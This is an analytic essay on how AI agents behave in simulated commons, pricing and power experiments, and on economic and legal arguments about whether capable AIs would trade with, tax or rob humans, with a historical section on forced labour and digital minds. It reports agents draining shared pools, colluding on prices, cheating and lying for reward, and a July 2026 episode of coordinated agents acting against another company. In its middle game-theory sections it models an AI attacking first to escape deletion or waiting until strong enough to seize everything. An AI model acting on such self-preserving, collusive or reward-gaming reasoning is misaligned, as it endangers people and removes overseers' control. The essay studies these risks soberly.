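The agents in these fisheries had equal rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of money that doubled after each round, up to $120. In the unequal versions, three of them took their shares first. A "boss" then saw what they had done and could take up to the same maximum as the others, while a "king" could take everything that was left. Borah tested 11 models, with 12 rounds and five runs per condition.

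Groups of equals mostly sustained the pool. With a boss, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 per cent on average. With a king it fell by 72.7 per cent, and by 87.3 per cent when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. Newer models did not consistently do better. Under a truthful king, GPT-4o's groups lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs, while GPT-5's groups never did.

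The kings who emptied the pool acted against their own interests. Each player received a third of what it took and a quarter of what remained. If the subjects left $60, a king who took it all got $20 and ended the game, while a king who took nothing got $15 and had a full pool the next round. When Borah asked six of the models directly, they chose the patient policy over immediate gain at least 92 per cent of the time, but several still grabbed the money when they played the king. GPT-4o's kings usually waited until the last round to take a large share, and they behaved most like the human players in the laboratory experiment that Borah adapted.

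The subjects could not talk to each other, punish the king or remove him, so this is evidence about what agents do with power, not about whether they submit to it. An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), let agents submit to one another in a world without government. In all four runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, directly or through a chain of superiors. The researchers modelled the experiment on Thomas Hobbes's theory that people accept a sovereign to escape disorder. Four runs are too few to show a general tendency, and the language model may have learned Hobbes's theory from its training text.

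Agents may respond differently to leaders with limited powers. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that leaders can improve how a group deliberates over a shared resource. Its elected leaders could guide the discussion, but each agent decided its own catch. Rehm tested a stronger form of leadership, in which one agent could pass laws alone. Under severe scarcity, six of 40 groups avoided starvation, compared with one under majority vote. That difference could be due to chance, and both the reserve and longer reasoning did better.

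### The treatment of outsiders

Most of these experiments don't test how agents treat outsiders, because everyone affected is a player. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* by dividing 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. Each agent then split points between two recipients, choosing from 13 divisions that ranged from favouring one to favouring the other. When one recipient came from each group, the agents favoured the one from their own group.

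The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was human. It could return when the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans. Wang and colleagues think the models learned group favouritism from human text and a separate norm of fairness towards people. If so, the norm protects humans because they are human, not because they are weak, and it would not protect a digital mind outside the agents' own group.

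Pricing experiments come closer to the cartel described earlier. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that language models setting prices for rival firms can drift into charging more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Older pricing programs often needed long training to do this, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes, while a language model can start from ordinary written instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, and found that collusion weakens when the sellers differ or there are more of them. Variety among AI systems may therefore give buyers some protection, but the systems' readiness to cooperate with each other would not.

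In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents being tested acted together against the outside AI company Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees this as a serious warning. According to the introduction to the lectures Christiano and Wiblin published, the episode followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI systems to seize power, and the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them.

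In the Breakthrough Journal, two sceptics who say they have no special expertise in AI find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the agents had learned their tactics in training, which rewarded cheating that went undetected. The testers then gave the agents impossible tasks and deliberately switched off safeguards that OpenAI uses in its commercial products. The sceptics add that every high-profile incident so far has involved models in settings designed to test their limits.

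In both accounts, the rewards used in training caused the behaviour. The accounts differ mainly on how far it would carry over to other settings, and one incident under unusual conditions cannot settle that. But if the sceptics are right, that is not very reassuring about a machine civilisation, because agents that have learned to work together at an outsider's expense can do harm whether or not they have any will of their own.

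### What the experiments cannot show

Language models are trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, overfishing and the rise of kings, so an agent that cooperates may be repeating what it learned from that text. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small models with people in repeated games, and all five cooperated at a different rate from the people. AI systems that learned mainly by competing with one another might behave differently from both people and these models.

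The results also depend heavily on the design of the experiment. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules of interaction, while keeping the same models and payoffs, could alter outcomes about as much as switching to a different model family. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing whether each result holds when the wording, the character the agent plays or the way it receives its memories changes. Few of the findings above have passed such a test, and Rehm's votes show how much one added sentence can affect a result.

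The stakes are also small, because losing a place in a simulated fishery or winning as king has no effect on an agent outside the simulation. Agents that give way under these conditions might resist if the loser were actually deleted, or if the winner gained control over the computers that everyone else runs on.

Finally, the runs are short. Twelve rounds are enough to see whether a king empties the pool, but not whether he would use his gains to build a police force, retrain his subjects or choose his successor. The experimenter also assigns power at the start and ends the game on schedule, so the runs don't test whether a ruler could keep power if his subjects had time to try to take it away.

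## When the strong gain more by trading than by taking

The kings in Borah's experiment earned more by taking less, because the money they left in the pool grew. Economists have a broader reason to expect restraint, since someone who is worse than a partner at every task can still do work worth paying for. An AI system that cared nothing for people might therefore leave them alone and pay them for their work.

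### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals, while a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals.

| | Chips per hour | Meals per hour | Chips given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up one chip for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. Both sides gain if they trade each meal for between 0.1 and 1 chip. At half a chip per meal, the person cooks 10 meals in an hour and earns 5 chips, when she could have made only 1 herself. The AI would have given up 10 chips to cook those meals, so it gains 5 by trading. An AI has little use for meals, but the same arithmetic applies to any work that people do relatively well, such as repairing machines.

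The person's work can even become more valuable as the AI improves. If the AI doubles its output of chips but gets no better at cooking, it gives up 2 chips for each meal it cooks, so it would trade up to 20 chips for ten meals. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the economist Noah Smith for a similar argument, that AI systems may be so good at their most valuable work that they would lose a great deal by doing anything else.

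But an AI can copy itself and put one copy to work in the kitchen, so its time isn't scarce in the way a busy lawyer's is, though the hardware and energy that run the copies may be. Salib and Goldstein conclude that people keep a comparative advantage only if their work uses little of whatever resource the AI is shortest of. People are well placed if that resource is chips, which a human body doesn't need, but not if it is energy, because people have to eat and the AI could do the same work with less. If energy is the scarce resource, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An outdated digital mind would be in trouble in either case, because it needs both chips and energy to exist.

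Even when trade is profitable, taking may be more profitable. Suppose the AI could make 8 chips an hour with the land and energy that the person in the example uses. If it seized them, it would gain those 8 chips but lose the 5 an hour it gains by trading with her, leaving it 3 an hour better off. If it loses 3,000 chips to damage and resistance during the seizure, it makes up the loss in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Patience made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it favours theft, because the AI bears the loss once and keeps gaining every hour afterwards.

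If the person's land would yield the AI less than 5 chips an hour, the AI does better by trading, even if it would lose nothing by stealing the land. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but whether it is also better than robbery depends on how much the weaker party's resources are worth without them. Horses probably kept a comparative advantage in some farm work after tractors arrived, but most were no longer worth the cost of their feed. Better technology might raise the value of the person's land to the AI indefinitely, while the amount she can cook is limited by the hours in her day.

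She could also rent the land to the AI for 7 chips an hour and live somewhere cheaper. Both would gain, and she wouldn't have to work. But her income would depend on the AI accepting that she owns the land.

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, argues that this is because humans can't communicate with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing off pests and carrying glue into cracks. She estimates that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day. People can't get most of these services by force, and they can't buy them because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

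Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. That is a real gain from trade, but a small one for the weaker side, because the ants would have to give up the house even if they left alive and perhaps with some honey.

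### What contracts would change

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask why humans and AI systems might fight even when both would gain from trade. They blame the law, which now treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. If the company finds that the system has goals of its own, it has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and the courts would take the company's side. A capable AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and people who expect that attack have reason to act sooner.

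Their model treats humans and AIs as two players. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the usual payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack. Punishing AIs for bad behaviour would not help much, since they already expect deletion. The threat of retaliation in later rounds fails too, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

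Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. Owners could still make an AI work almost entirely for them, but they could not destroy it. In their example, with this right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 instead of 0, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This keeps the peace only because there is enough to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 and the humans need more than 3,000, so if exploitation brought in 3,999 in total, no division would satisfy both. Humans also give something up for as long as they honour the right, which gives AIs a reason to doubt that humans will honour it.

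A right to make contracts is different because both sides gain from each contract. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Without courts, they face another prisoner's dilemma, and neither will risk the deal. If a court makes cheats pay damages and costs, a buyer who refuses to pay gets 2 instead of 5. The buyer gets 3 by honouring the deal, so both sides honour it.

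AIs would need two other kinds of rights to make contracts worth having. Property rights would let an AI keep what it earned. Rights under tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, would stop a customer from starting negotiations by threatening to delete the AI.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to fight, because whoever won the war would control the courts. But courts can enforce a trade of computing time for a vaccine, and the two sides can keep making such trades. If each side gains 3 units of value per trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a surprise attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade becomes the best course for both.

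Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. This is too optimistic, because an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ, the discount factor from one deal to the next, is above 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of deals is enough. The condition is fairly easy to meet with one deal a day, since the players need only value a gain in a year's time at about 80 per cent of the same gain now, but with one deal a year they would have to value it at more than 99.94 per cent. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of deals, so their conclusion may still hold.

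A more serious problem is that the model fixes the reward for an attack at 5,000, no matter when it happens. Trade makes both sides richer, so there is more to steal later. After 10,000 deals humans would have earned another 30,000, and an AI might do best to trade peacefully until it was strong enough to take everything. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on not using their wealth to become more dangerous. They also think that giving AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement and unsupervised copying would make humans less safe. These restrictions matter because the model applies only to AIs of moderate power, for which a war would be a real risk. An AI that could win easily and needed nothing from people would have no reason to agree to a deal.

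There is also a problem of trust. Even when trade pays best, a player who expects an attack should attack first, since being caught unprepared is worth 0 and a mutual war is worth 1,000. Let V be the value of continued peaceful trade to one player, and p the chance that the other player will trade peacefully. Trading is worth pV, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is the better bet if

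p ≥ 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

If V is 6,000, the player must think the other is at least 50 per cent likely to keep the peace. If V is 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Valuable trade therefore makes peace less dependent on trust. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would also build trust directly, by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Another study found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, people on each side could do much the same kinds of work, so the evidence doesn't show how a group treats another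 whose work it no longer needs.

### Would robbing humans frighten other AIs?

A second argument for AI property rights does not depend on human work having any value. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes it in *The case for AI property rights*. He imagines a time when people do no useful work and live on income from land and shares. He argues that AIs with property of their own would leave human owners alone, because robbing one group makes all the others fear they are next. Frightened owners work and invest less, so even the robbers find less to buy.

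Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win the resulting war. He thinks they refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mostly because the theft would destroy trust in property everywhere.

He also points to Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. By his account, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The civil war at the time also contributed to the fall. Because the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, the collapse in output is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of what would happen if the victims produced nothing.

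In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast, Filan raised the difficulty that the AIs could rob only those who contribute nothing and reassure everyone else. Assadi replied by imagining three kinds of AI, A, B and C, ordered from weakest to best. If AI keeps improving, the A systems will one day be obsolete too, and they will want to live on their savings. If C robs humans for being useless, the A systems can expect the same treatment, so they might strike, demand higher pay, or destroy their own hardware before anyone could seize it.

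This is the most persuasive part of Assadi's case, because the weak gain allies who are protecting themselves. But Filan pointed out that upgrades might keep older AIs useful. He also noted that a strong AI could run copies of itself on the hardware of the AIs it robbed. That gives A more reason to defend the property system and C more reason to break it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer arguments of this kind in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AIs could respect property rights among themselves without extending them to humans, just as a man can take eggs from his own hen without his neighbours thinking him a thief. AIs might also have better ways of trusting each other than watching how they treat third parties, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a new AI to look after the interests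 of both. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trap.

They also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. Nobody can predict when the human residents will take over or what government they will set up, but the mice clearly will not stay in charge. On this view, a world in which feeble humans own most of the wealth would be just as unstable.

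Assadi doubts that AIs will find it so easy to trust each other. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that helped build a joint agent could hide a back door in it. He is right about present systems, but neither side can know whether the same will be true of much more capable ones.

The disagreement is largely about how AIs would choose which owners to rob. If they rob whoever is no longer useful, every AI that expects to become obsolete has something to fear, but no AI needs to worry if they rob humans because they are human. Assadi sees no reason for AIs to divide owners into AIs and humans when both will be working in the same companies. He thinks the most likely way to create such a division is to deny AIs rights, and he compares the result to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. But a division between AIs and humans would be easy to recognise, which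 would help AIs that rob humans to reassure other AIs.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, because there would then be no other owners whose fear mattered. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without more hardware, at 5 to 10 per cent. He last edited the essay in January 2026, before Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether one AI will dominate, and add that several AIs might merge to avoid what they would lose by competing.

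It is also unclear why a company would pay to build an AI that owned its wages. Assadi answers that companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay them, which would reward progress in giving AIs the right goals. Filan objects that a company able to do this could train its AIs to respect humans directly, and would hardly need the property system. Assadi thinks that the first AIs will be easy to train but that the values of later ones will drift, and that property rights would protect people then. As a compromise, he suggests that companies might keep a share of what their AIs earn.

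### Conquerors who kept their own property secure

Conquerors have often robbed outsiders while enforcing strict property law among themselves. If Assadi is right, this should have worried the conquerors' own people.

The removal of the Cherokee is a difficult case for Assadi. By the 1820s many Cherokee had taken up the kind of farming the United States government urged on them, and they had treaties with it. In 1832 Georgia gave much of their land to white residents by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the policy hurt Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the wars against those tribes grew worse.

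But those costs came from other Native nations, who had good reason to think they were next. White landowners do not seem to have feared for their own titles, because it was clear enough whom the government would rob and whom it would protect. Sales of federal land boomed in the mid-1830s.

Assadi also points out that many conquerors did not take everything. The British left some Indian royal houses their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they defeated. This is some comfort, but the conquerors may have held back because they wanted taxpayers and workers, a motive that would disappear if the conquered had nothing to contribute. (*When forced labour produces more than free labour* covers what conquerors gained from workers who had no choice.)

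Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which the stronger side gained by taking everything. In the nineteenth century, British colonists fought a short war against the Aboriginal Tasmanians, removed most of the survivors and kept the island. He attributes this to a huge gap in technology and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He concludes that the danger to humans is greatest if they suddenly face a separate and far more powerful society of AIs, and smaller if AIs develop gradually inside human companies and law. But the Cherokee had decades of contact, treaties and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, and were still forced off their land, so gradual contact under a partly shared legal system is not enough to protect people.

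Assadi illustrates the more hopeful case with Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better organised but does not rob him. However, both operate under a state stronger than either.

### Trade without a common enforcer

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what would happen if no state could control a superintelligent AI. He imagines one that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He starts with a case in which people can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

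| People's position | What restrains the AI | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than the theft would | Penalties, such as limits on its electricity | Trades |
| They cannot punish it, but can move to the territory of a rival AI | Losing producers to the rival | Takes part of what they make |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Lower output in future | Taxes them |
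| They face an AI that has only one chance to steal | People make only enough for themselves until it pays | Pays in advance |

The second and third cases depend on patience. Suppose the AI can seize everything, which brings 10 now and 2 in every later period, because people who have lost everything produce little. Or it can tax them and collect 6 each period. By the same reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taxing is at least as good when

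δ ≥ (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5.

Thompson expects an ageless AI to be patient enough to meet this condition. The idea that a secure ruler has a stake in what its subjects produce comes from the economist Mancur Olson. (See *Whether free societies outgrow dictatorships*.)

In the fourth case, the AI cannot gain from a long relationship, but it also cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. People can refuse to mine more than they need until the AI pays them. If the zinc is worth 5 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and leaving people alone is worth 4, the AI will pay in advance as long as a gain at delivery is worth at least 80 per cent as much to it as the same gain now. Thompson adapts this from a study of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

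He says that people are worse off at each step, but his own payoffs do not fully support this. If the AI pays in advance, people do as well as they did when they could punish theft, and better than under taxation, because only in this case does he let them withhold their work. A permanent ruler's subjects might also threaten to stop working, and either kind of AI might respond by forcing people to work.

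Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. His model leaves out another route to that outcome. The figure of 2 for later periods depends on the AI getting little from the mines once it has robbed the miners. If it could clear the people out and run the mines itself for 8 a period, it would gain more from seizure than from taxation at every discount factor, and its long life would add to the gain. Thompson suggests that people would stay useful because of their comparative advantage in ordinary work, but this again raises the question of whether their work is worth more than the land and energy they use.

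Even if the model is right, most of it describes how people survive under a predatory ruler. The ruler takes whatever share suits it, so their property is not secure, and it lets them live because they are profitable. The third step of the hopeful argument requires a respect that also covers the sick, the old and anyone else who costs more than they produce.

### When others pay for the weak

People with nothing to sell might still be safe if somebody else values them enough to pay for their safety. In the example of the cook, the AI would gain 3 chips an hour by taking her land instead of trading with her. If another person or AI cares enough about her to pay the first AI 4 chips an hour to leave her alone, everyone is better off than if the AI had taken the land. Thompson suggests something similar for an AI whose work does harm as a side effect. People could pay it to stop, if they and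 the AI could agree on terms and enforce them cheaply enough.

Differences in values make such bargains easier. An AI that only wants to make as many chips as possible does not care where it makes them, while most people care a great deal about Earth. If people had a recognised claim to resources elsewhere in the solar system, they could exchange it for a guarantee that the AI would leave Earth alone, and each side would give up what it valued less. In a very rich civilisation, protecting the weak might also take only a small share of resources. If the weak need a thousandth of all resources, and those who care about them own a hundredth, they could provide all of it with a tenth of what they own.

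But this kind of protection works only if the carers own property, the strong respect their ownership, and the carers are willing to pay. Salib and Goldstein observe that most consumers will pay little to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and that factory farming is legal and common. Yet many of these consumers could afford to pay more, and the animals' protectors are far from powerless. If people treat weak digital minds the same way, higher incomes alone will not protect those minds.

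Payment can also encourage threats. An AI that learns how much people will pay to save a village has a reason to threaten villages it has no other use for. People could refuse to pay extortioners, but they would need to tell an extortioner from an AI that really wanted the land.

People who want to mistreat the weak can trade too. If a digital mind belongs to whoever owns the computer it runs on, someone who wants to treat it cruelly can buy it as lawfully as someone who wants to free it. Unless the law gives the mind rights that its owner cannot sell, it is safe only if its protectors are willing to pay more than those who would mistreat it.

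## When forced labour produces more than free labour

Most people who buy a digital mind will want its work, and few will want it to suffer. If workers who were free to leave always produced more, even a greedy owner would have reason to free them. But employers obtained most of their labour by force or the threat of it for most of history, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, and many of those employers cared a great deal about profit.

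### Why an owner keeps a less productive slave

Suppose a free worker produces more than a slave but also costs more. The figures are invented.

| | Free worker | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 100 | 70 |
| Wage or keep | 60 | 20 |
| Left for the owner | 40 | 50 |

The owner makes 10 more from the slave, although the country produces 30 less. The economist Evsey Domar gives the general condition. According to Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, an owner who cares only about profit will refuse to free a slave unless

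Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws,

where Pf and Ps are what the free worker and the slave produce, and Wf and Ws are what they cost. Historians used to assume that technical progress would end slavery, because motivated workers make better use of new methods. Domar replies that progress also tends to raise free wages, so both sides of the condition may grow. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, made American slavery much more profitable.

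Higher output does not guarantee faster growth either, because growth depends on how much a society invests. If free workers spend their whole wage and owners invest the rest, slavery leaves 50 to invest and freedom only 40. Freedom does better if the workers save more than 10 of their 60, or if they use their wages to learn skills that a slave would have no reason to learn.

Slavery is most tempting when free wages are far above the cost of keeping a worker alive, and Domar thought this most likely where land was plentiful. His main example is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars and could not pay its large army out of taxes, so it gave soldiers estates to live on. But an estate yielded nothing without peasants, and Russia's conquests had opened up better land for them to move to.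 When any family can farm good land for itself, nobody will work for a landlord for less than they could make on their own farm, and paying them that much leaves the landlord nothing. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. The Russian government wanted the landowners, so it took away the peasants' right to move.

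Domar accepts that free land leads to serfdom only if a government is willing to impose it. The northern United States had plenty of land and filled it mostly with family farms. England after the Black Death is a harder case for his theory. The plague left far more land for each surviving peasant, yet serfdom did not come back. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports that some historians attribute this to vacant farms, which gave peasants somewhere else to go.

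### How threats raise output and lower welfare

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model in which scarce labour can lead to either more coercion or less. An employer offers a worker a contract with a bonus if the job succeeds and a punishment if it fails. The employer also decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes it worse for the worker to refuse. The worker then either runs away or accepts the contract and decides how hard to try.

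Suppose the job succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and one more unit of guns makes running away worse for the worker by 1. The employer can then lower the bonus by 1 and increase the punishment by 1, and she will still stay. The gap between what she gets for success and for failure is the same as before, so she tries just as hard, but she is worse off by 1 either way. The employer saves 1 only when the job succeeds, or 0.6 on average, and has to pay for the guns. Together they lose at least 0.4.

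Guns save an employer more when jobs succeed more often, so an employer who wants hard work has more reason to buy them. Once he has them, he demands more effort because it costs him less in bonuses. In the model, coercion therefore raises effort and output but always lowers the combined welfare of employers and workers. A planner who looked only at output would miss this loss.

Scarce labour raises the price of the crop, which makes effort more valuable and coercion more profitable. It also improves the worker's alternatives, so the employer has to pay more for effort, asks for less of it and coerces less. Coercion increases if scarcity raises the price of the crop by more than it raises the value of those alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why serfdom declined in western Europe as the population fell, but grew harsher in the east. Western serfs could look for work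 in the towns, while in the east scarcity probably mainly raised the price of farm goods.

The model also implies that workers are worse off with a more productive employer, because he has more to gain from coercing them. A market in slaves therefore harms those already enslaved, since it moves them towards the most productive owners. In an ordinary labour market, moving to a more productive firm usually helps the worker.

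### Work that punishment spoils

Fenoaltea (1984) argues in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* that force works better for jobs that mainly need effort than for jobs that mainly need care. The threat of pain can make people dig faster, but it also makes them anxious and therefore careless. At the silver mines of Potosí in the Andes, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free.

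Owners also had to consider how much a careless or resentful worker could ruin. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave worked with about $200 of property vulnerable to such damage, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. A Roman slave could tend about five iugera of vines (roughly three acres), which cost about five times the slave's price to establish. Whipping workers was therefore much riskier for owners of vineyards than for owners of cotton fields.

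*Slavery and Freedom*, by Dari-Mattiacci, gives another reason why some Roman masters preferred rewards. They could not easily tell how hard a skilled slave was trying. When a threat works, the master never has to carry it out, so he loses nothing. But a master who often mistakes bad luck for laziness will punish slaves who did their best, and each flogging damages someone he has paid for and perhaps trained. Rewards may then cost him less. Some Roman slaves earned enough to buy their freedom, and a few former slaves became richer than senators. Dari-Mattiacci concludes that the harder it is for a master to monitor a slave, the more often he will use rewards.

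Ordinary plantation slaves in the American South had almost no hope of buying their freedom. If freedom always raised output, slaves everywhere should have been able to do so. In the example above, a freed slave would produce 100. If she paid her former owner 55 a year, he would gain 5, and she would have 45 to live on instead of 20. But in Fenoaltea's model, free workers could not compete with slaves at plantation work, so a freed field hand would not have produced enough to pay her price. A slave who wants to buy her freedom also needs an owner who keeps promises, because in law everything she saves already belongs to him.

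### Cotton, silver and Russian grain

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Fogel and Engerman made the best-known case that forced labour was productive. They compared southern and northern farms in 1860 using an efficiency index. The index combines output per worker, per unit of capital and per unit of land, with weights related to each input's share of income (San José State University). They found southern slave agriculture 35 per cent more efficient than northern family farming.

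Fogel and Engerman attributed part of the advantage to gang labour. The National Humanities Center describes how planters divided cultivation into simple tasks, which field hands carried out in step under an overseer or driver with a whip. Parman's university lecture slides, *American Economic History* (2012), state that a slave in a gang produced as much in 35 minutes as a farmer using traditional methods did in an hour. Fenoaltea would expect force to be effective for this kind of work.

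A review in The New York Review of Books argued that the index could not support several of the book's conclusions. One problem is that the index values output at market prices. The economic historian Gavin Wright pointed out that 1860 was an exceptional year for cotton, so a region that grew a lot of it would look efficient whoever did the work. Even if the figures are right, the index counts hours of labour without accounting for how much the workers suffered.

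According to the economics website Econlib, Fogel and Engerman also believed planters had relied less on coercion than earlier historians supposed. The disappearance of gang labour after the Civil War is evidence against this. If gangs had produced so much more without much force, planters could have shared the gain with free workers and kept the system going. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the system had depended on coercion, so it could not survive once workers could refuse.

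Historians also disagree about why slaves came to pick so much more cotton in a day. The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *The Baptist Question Redux*, puts the increase at 400 per cent and compares two explanations. The historian Edward Baptist emphasises harsher coercion, while others emphasise new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. Pseudoerasmus finds it hard to believe that earlier slaves had worked so far below their physical limit. Both explanations could be right, since planters could use force to keep people at their limit while better plants raised the amount they could pick. In that case, the planters took the gain from the slaves' higher productivity.

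Forced labour that was profitable for owners could still leave a region poor. From 1573 to 1812, the mita system required more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares districts just inside the mita's boundary with similar ones just outside it. Nearly two centuries after the mita ended, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common. Dell attributes this partly to the large private estates that grew up outside the boundary, whose owners obtained roads. Life on those estates was hardly free either, so her result shows the lasting harm of one harsh system relative to another.

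The end of Russian serfdom in 1861 is a more direct test of the effect of freedom. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares provinces where most peasants had been serfs with provinces where few had been. The provinces with more serfs had been poorer. After abolition, their farm productivity, industrial output and peasant nutrition improved more than in the other provinces, but they only partly caught up. Markevich and Zhuravskaya think serfs had held back effort because their lord would demand more the year after a good harvest. The reform also put much of the land under village communes that periodically redivided it, which reduced the gains.

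The effect of forced labour on output varied across these cases. Supervised gangs probably produced more cotton than free farmers would have, but Russian peasants grew more grain once they were free. In both countries most owners fought to keep the system because they cared about their own share of the output, not the total.

### Workers that an owner can copy and reset

Several limits on forced labour came from the human body. A Roman master who flogged a skilled slave damaged his own investment. The owner of a digital mind could save a copy before punishing it and restore the copy afterwards, losing little more than computing time. He could also record everything the mind did, and might be able to inspect its reasoning, so he would rarely mistake bad luck for laziness. On Dari-Mattiacci's account, both changes favour threats over rewards. Fear might still spoil careful work, but an owner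 could try to edit out the anxiety, or keep only the copies that worked well under pressure.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a digital mind that could not leave would be even worse off than a serf, because its owner could very easily coerce it by threatening to delete it. Workers in the model also avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to a coercive employer, and prefer skills that would help them elsewhere. This gave human workers a little influence over what their employers could gain. But an owner who trained one copy of a digital mind could run a thousand more with the same skills, and could test copies under different conditions to see whether they were hiding abilities.

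Domar's theory is more hopeful, at least about ownership. In a country so crowded that free workers earn barely enough to live on, a free worker costs little more than a slave and is less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless. Domar observes that they then become free "provided they stay poor". If anyone may copy a good worker, copying could very quickly make workers this plentiful, and the owners of the computers would take the place of the landlords. But if only one company may copy a skilled mind, that mind's work stays scarce, and the company has the same reason as the Russian landlords to stop it from leaving.

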